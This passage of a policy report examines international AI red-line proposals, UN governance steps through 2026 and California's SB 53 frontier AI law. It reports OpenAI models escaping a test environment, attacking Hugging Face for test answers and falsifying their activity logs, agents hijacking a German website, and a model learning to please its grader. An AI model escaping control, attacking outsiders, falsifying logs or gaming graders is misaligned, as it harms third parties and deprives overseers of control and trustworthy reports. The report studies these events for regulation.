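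The campaign also cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. A country can give up its own landmines whatever others do, but most countries have no frontier model to give up. A red-lines treaty without the United States and China would therefore leave out the places where most of the danger arises. Its members could still bar non-compliant models from their markets, which might have a large effect if the members included the European Union.

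### The objections

A common worry is that the lines are too vague to enforce. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, concedes much of this and uses "power-seeking" as its example of a hard case. An AI agent that obtains more computing power to finish a user's task has increased its power, and a chatbot that argues persuasively may have done so too. The essay suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then studying examples to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication should be easier to define than power-seeking, because copying is an identifiable act.

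The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how much work remains in defining red lines. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. But OpenAI had not released these agents, and a website for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack crossed no red line, even though it was exactly the kind of incident people fear.

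The second challenge in the OECD essay is compliance. The essay would require developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within the lines. It says they "probably" cannot do this for many current language models, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and people keep finding new ways to trick them. The essay argues that safety rules should depend on what humanity needs, whether or not developers can yet meet them. Nuclear regulators, for example, set how unlikely an accident must be, and an operator cannot build without showing that its design is safe enough.

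That principle is reasonable, but it makes the proposal much more drastic than it first appears. If no developer can prove that a large language model will never help with a biological weapon, a strict rule prohibits large language models. To keep using them, governments would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a good record in tests, and the red line would become a limit on acceptable risk. The Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't specify which of these its signatories want.

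Others fear that red lines would stop innovation. At AI Safety Connect, an event at the UN that week where the organisers presented the call, the physicist Anthony Aguirre replied that "unregulated, unbridled AI development" is not the same as progress, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. He seems right about most of the proposed bans on uses of AI, since no valuable product depends on social scoring or on impersonating people. A strict burden of proof for AI behaviours would hold back innovation much more.

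In response to concerns about rivalry between states, the campaign argues that even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and that red lines are the minimum they can agree on. The Cold War treaties support this. But a government also has to believe that its rival is complying, so the argument depends on how well compliance can be verified.

### Putting a number on a line

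Compliance with a red line would be easier to verify if the line were a number. Some companies have already written their own limits, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines quotes one of OpenAI's: if a model reaches a critical level of cyberattack ability, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Someone still has to judge when a model has reached that level. A single measure of general ability would require less judgement, and perplexity is one candidate.

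Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it comes directly from the loss used in training:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model gives the right word a probability of 10% every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would have to set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is an appealing measure because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model and the test text can calculate.

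But a company could easily game the measure. It could halve every probability its model produces and spread the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. The right word's probability would fall from 50% to about 25% and the perplexity would rise from 2 to 4, yet the model would still rank the same word first. Inspectors could catch this trick if they had the original model, but not if they saw only the numbers.

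Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with because it can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies that had reached the limit could therefore keep building more capable agents. They would also rely more on the kind of training that moved a model towards pleasing its grader in the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

Perplexity is precise but only loosely connected to danger. A red line such as "no unauthorised self-replication" addresses a danger directly, but it has no numerical threshold. A workable agreement would probably need tests of specific dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already run such tests under their safety frameworks. The campaign acknowledges that the companies define a critical ability differently and that somebody would have to harmonise their definitions.

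### How governments responded

The UN was already building institutions for AI when Ressa spoke. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly had created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. The panel assesses evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming, but neither it nor the Dialogue can prohibit anything.

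On 24 September the Security Council debated AI and international security. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many speakers wanted formal measures to control military AI, including South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. That position ruled out the inspectorate the campaign wanted, whichever red lines were chosen.

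The Global Dialogue opened the next day. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, told delegates that AI's rise was unstoppable but could not be "ungovernable". Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called for oversight and safeguards. Her speech, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025), quotes Ressa on the importance of facts but does not take up Ressa's request for red lines.

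### The timetable for 2026

The organisers planned for states to endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, and for the Global Dialogue to define a fuller set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, they aimed only to have started the process of negotiating a binding treaty. Either the General Assembly would welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would begin them.

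In Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the General Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI*. The campaign held a workshop during the summit, one of six in its first six months. It reports that the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Its account of those six months mentions no red lines endorsed by the governments in Delhi. It also lists Pope Francis among the leaders supporting binding guardrails, although he died five months before the campaign's launch, so its claims of growing support need some caution.

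The panel published its first findings shortly before the Geneva dialogue, The Stack reported. In Geneva, Guterres called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control (Africanews, 2026). Such a ban was one of the campaign's examples, but he had no power to impose it. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, went further and called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

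Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that autumn's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting but, unlike crossing a red line, would not break the law. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the statement, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

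On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI. Kratsios again spoke for the United States and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

Washington was more willing to deal with Beijing directly. After a summit that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US treasury secretary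 Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the closest governments came to a red line that autumn. The agreement covers more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but "involved" could mean very little, and Bessent mentioned no way of checking compliance in his summary.

In a separate declaration in Paris on 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also commits them to publishing evaluation results in a standard format unless the results are sensitive. Shared tests would help anyone who later wanted to write a verifiable red line.

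By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had announced no international agreement on red lines. Some older prohibitions were in force, notably the European Union's bans on social scoring and subliminal manipulation by AI, but these cover only uses within the EU. On 23 November, Guterres had asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons should begin urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

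## SB 53, California's law on frontier AI

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a week after Ressa's speech at the UN. The law requires companies that build frontier models to publish their safety plans, follow them and report certain accidents to the state. It does not ban any kind of AI or set a standard that models must meet.

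### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required frontier companies to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo an outside audit every year, and to have a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice.

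The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put their recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The legislature passed the bill within days.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. OpenAI lobbied against it and warned in a public letter to Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but young ones often could not (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).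 The final bill largely met that objection, because lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

Lawmakers made further concessions to win over opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which was in the version the committee first approved. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, although some summaries of the law still give the old figure. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They let companies withhold from the public their assessments of models used only in-house. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

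### Who must do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. At full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about twelve days to perform that many operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

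| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new model, giving its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Leave whistleblowers free to speak, without retaliation | All frontier developers |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large ones only |
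| Add summaries of risk assessments to the report on each model | Large ones only |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months | Large ones only |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns | Large ones only |

The framework is the same kind of document that companies had promised in Seoul. It must explain, among other things, how the company protects the model's weights from theft and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. SB 53 prescribes these topics but not what a company must say about them. A company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

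SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

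Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports, but from January 2027 the Office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

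The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation, such as a dismissal, has to show that the report was probably a factor in it. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a more demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

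Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine. $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity, or evidence that other plaintiffs could use, is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

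### Trust but verify

Supporters describe the reasoning behind SB 53 as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) writes that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate a fast-changing technology too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The companies know most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose what they did. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can write better rules later.

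SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. A company's framework must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require companies to admit auditors. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write themselves, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a laboratory. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

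Whistleblowers and the ban on false statements provide some verification. Publication also helps, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it released. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did this within six weeks of the law taking effect.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If so, it had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

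OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

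The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI's reading may be right, though a court would not have to accept it, and it is awkward for a company to write a rule, find it ambiguous when it applies, and interpret it in its own favour on release day. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework.

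The dispute also shows how easily a careful company can comply with the law. If OpenAI had rewritten the sentence before the release and explained why, the Midas Project would have had no case, but the model would have been just as risky. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, made much the same point, calling an apparent violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

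The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models showed how narrow the law's reporting rules are. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part five days later. An AI system attacking an outside company without instructions sounds like just the sort of event a frontier AI law should bring to light. But SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four definitions:

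| Critical safety incident | What fitted | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or injury | There was a break-in, though the models were after the answers to a test | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The law lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control | Harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
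| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI had lost control | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Perhaps all of it | No injury needed, but each condition is open to dispute |

The second definition doesn't seem to cover smaller harms, even though it says only "harm", because a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised if there were none. The state's position on the first three definitions was well supported.

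At the hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Lawyers are unsure whether the fourth definition applies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but when they wrote in July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was arguably met, because the definition exempts only tests designed to bring out the behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

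Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in ability.

In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the models had falsified parts of their activity logs. That makes the deception condition much easier to satisfy. It is less clear whether the condition of increased risk was met, because the law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from. The danger was clearly greater than most people believed in June, but it is hard to say whether it was greater than with OpenAI's previous model. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it looks less secure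 than it did at the hearing.

This definition is somewhat backwards because a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how much the danger has grown, before it knows whether to file a report. A report should help others investigate those questions. Arnold and Llerena would rather companies report anything that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard.

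A report would not have revealed much in this case, since OpenAI had already published more than SB 53 requires. It would matter more for an incident the company had not disclosed. Mission Local mentions one from May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of OpenAI's connection to it only when Reuters reported it months later, and SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Even the outside investigation needed OpenAI's permission. The company limited it to 18 days of activity, and the researchers agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

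Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, and he and several safety advocates called the veto a mistake. Annual audits might well have exposed the weak monitoring. The kill switch would have helped less, because OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states.

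### Stronger rules and a lawsuit

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise the outsider's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. The monitoring requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not an escape that affected nobody outside the company.

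Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might still be necessary. The legislature could avoid most of that problem by applying the new duties only above the $500 million threshold.

That month OpenAI also said that Astra, a model in development, had reached a critical level of cyberattack ability, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had better security. Since January, SB 53 had required OpenAI to follow its published framework, so any pause the framework required had become a legal obligation. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework after the attack, as SB 53 allows.

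Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Its first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than SB 53. The state could therefore sue OpenAI despite a gap in the reporting rules, but Bonta acted only after the harm was done.

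Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. In early September he signed SB 813, which creates a system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of them. Neither law obliges a company to hire one, as Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out. On 18 September Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state officials until 16 November to study four changes to the law:

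- auditors stationed inside the large developers' laboratories
- independent checks of the safety documents that companies file
- a kill switch that auditors test regularly
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control

The officials recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended that the state be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These measures would replace much of SB 53's reliance on trust with verification.

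None of it is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so most new duties would not begin before 2028 unless the legislature passes them as urgent by a two-thirds vote.

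New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Both states copied California's definition word for word, so their laws have the same gap, and amending California's law would not fix theirs.

Federal law could override all three. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but by autumn 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law that would do so. The US Justice Department has a task force whose targets include California's AI laws, but it would have to persuade a court to strike down SB 53. The law was still in force in November.
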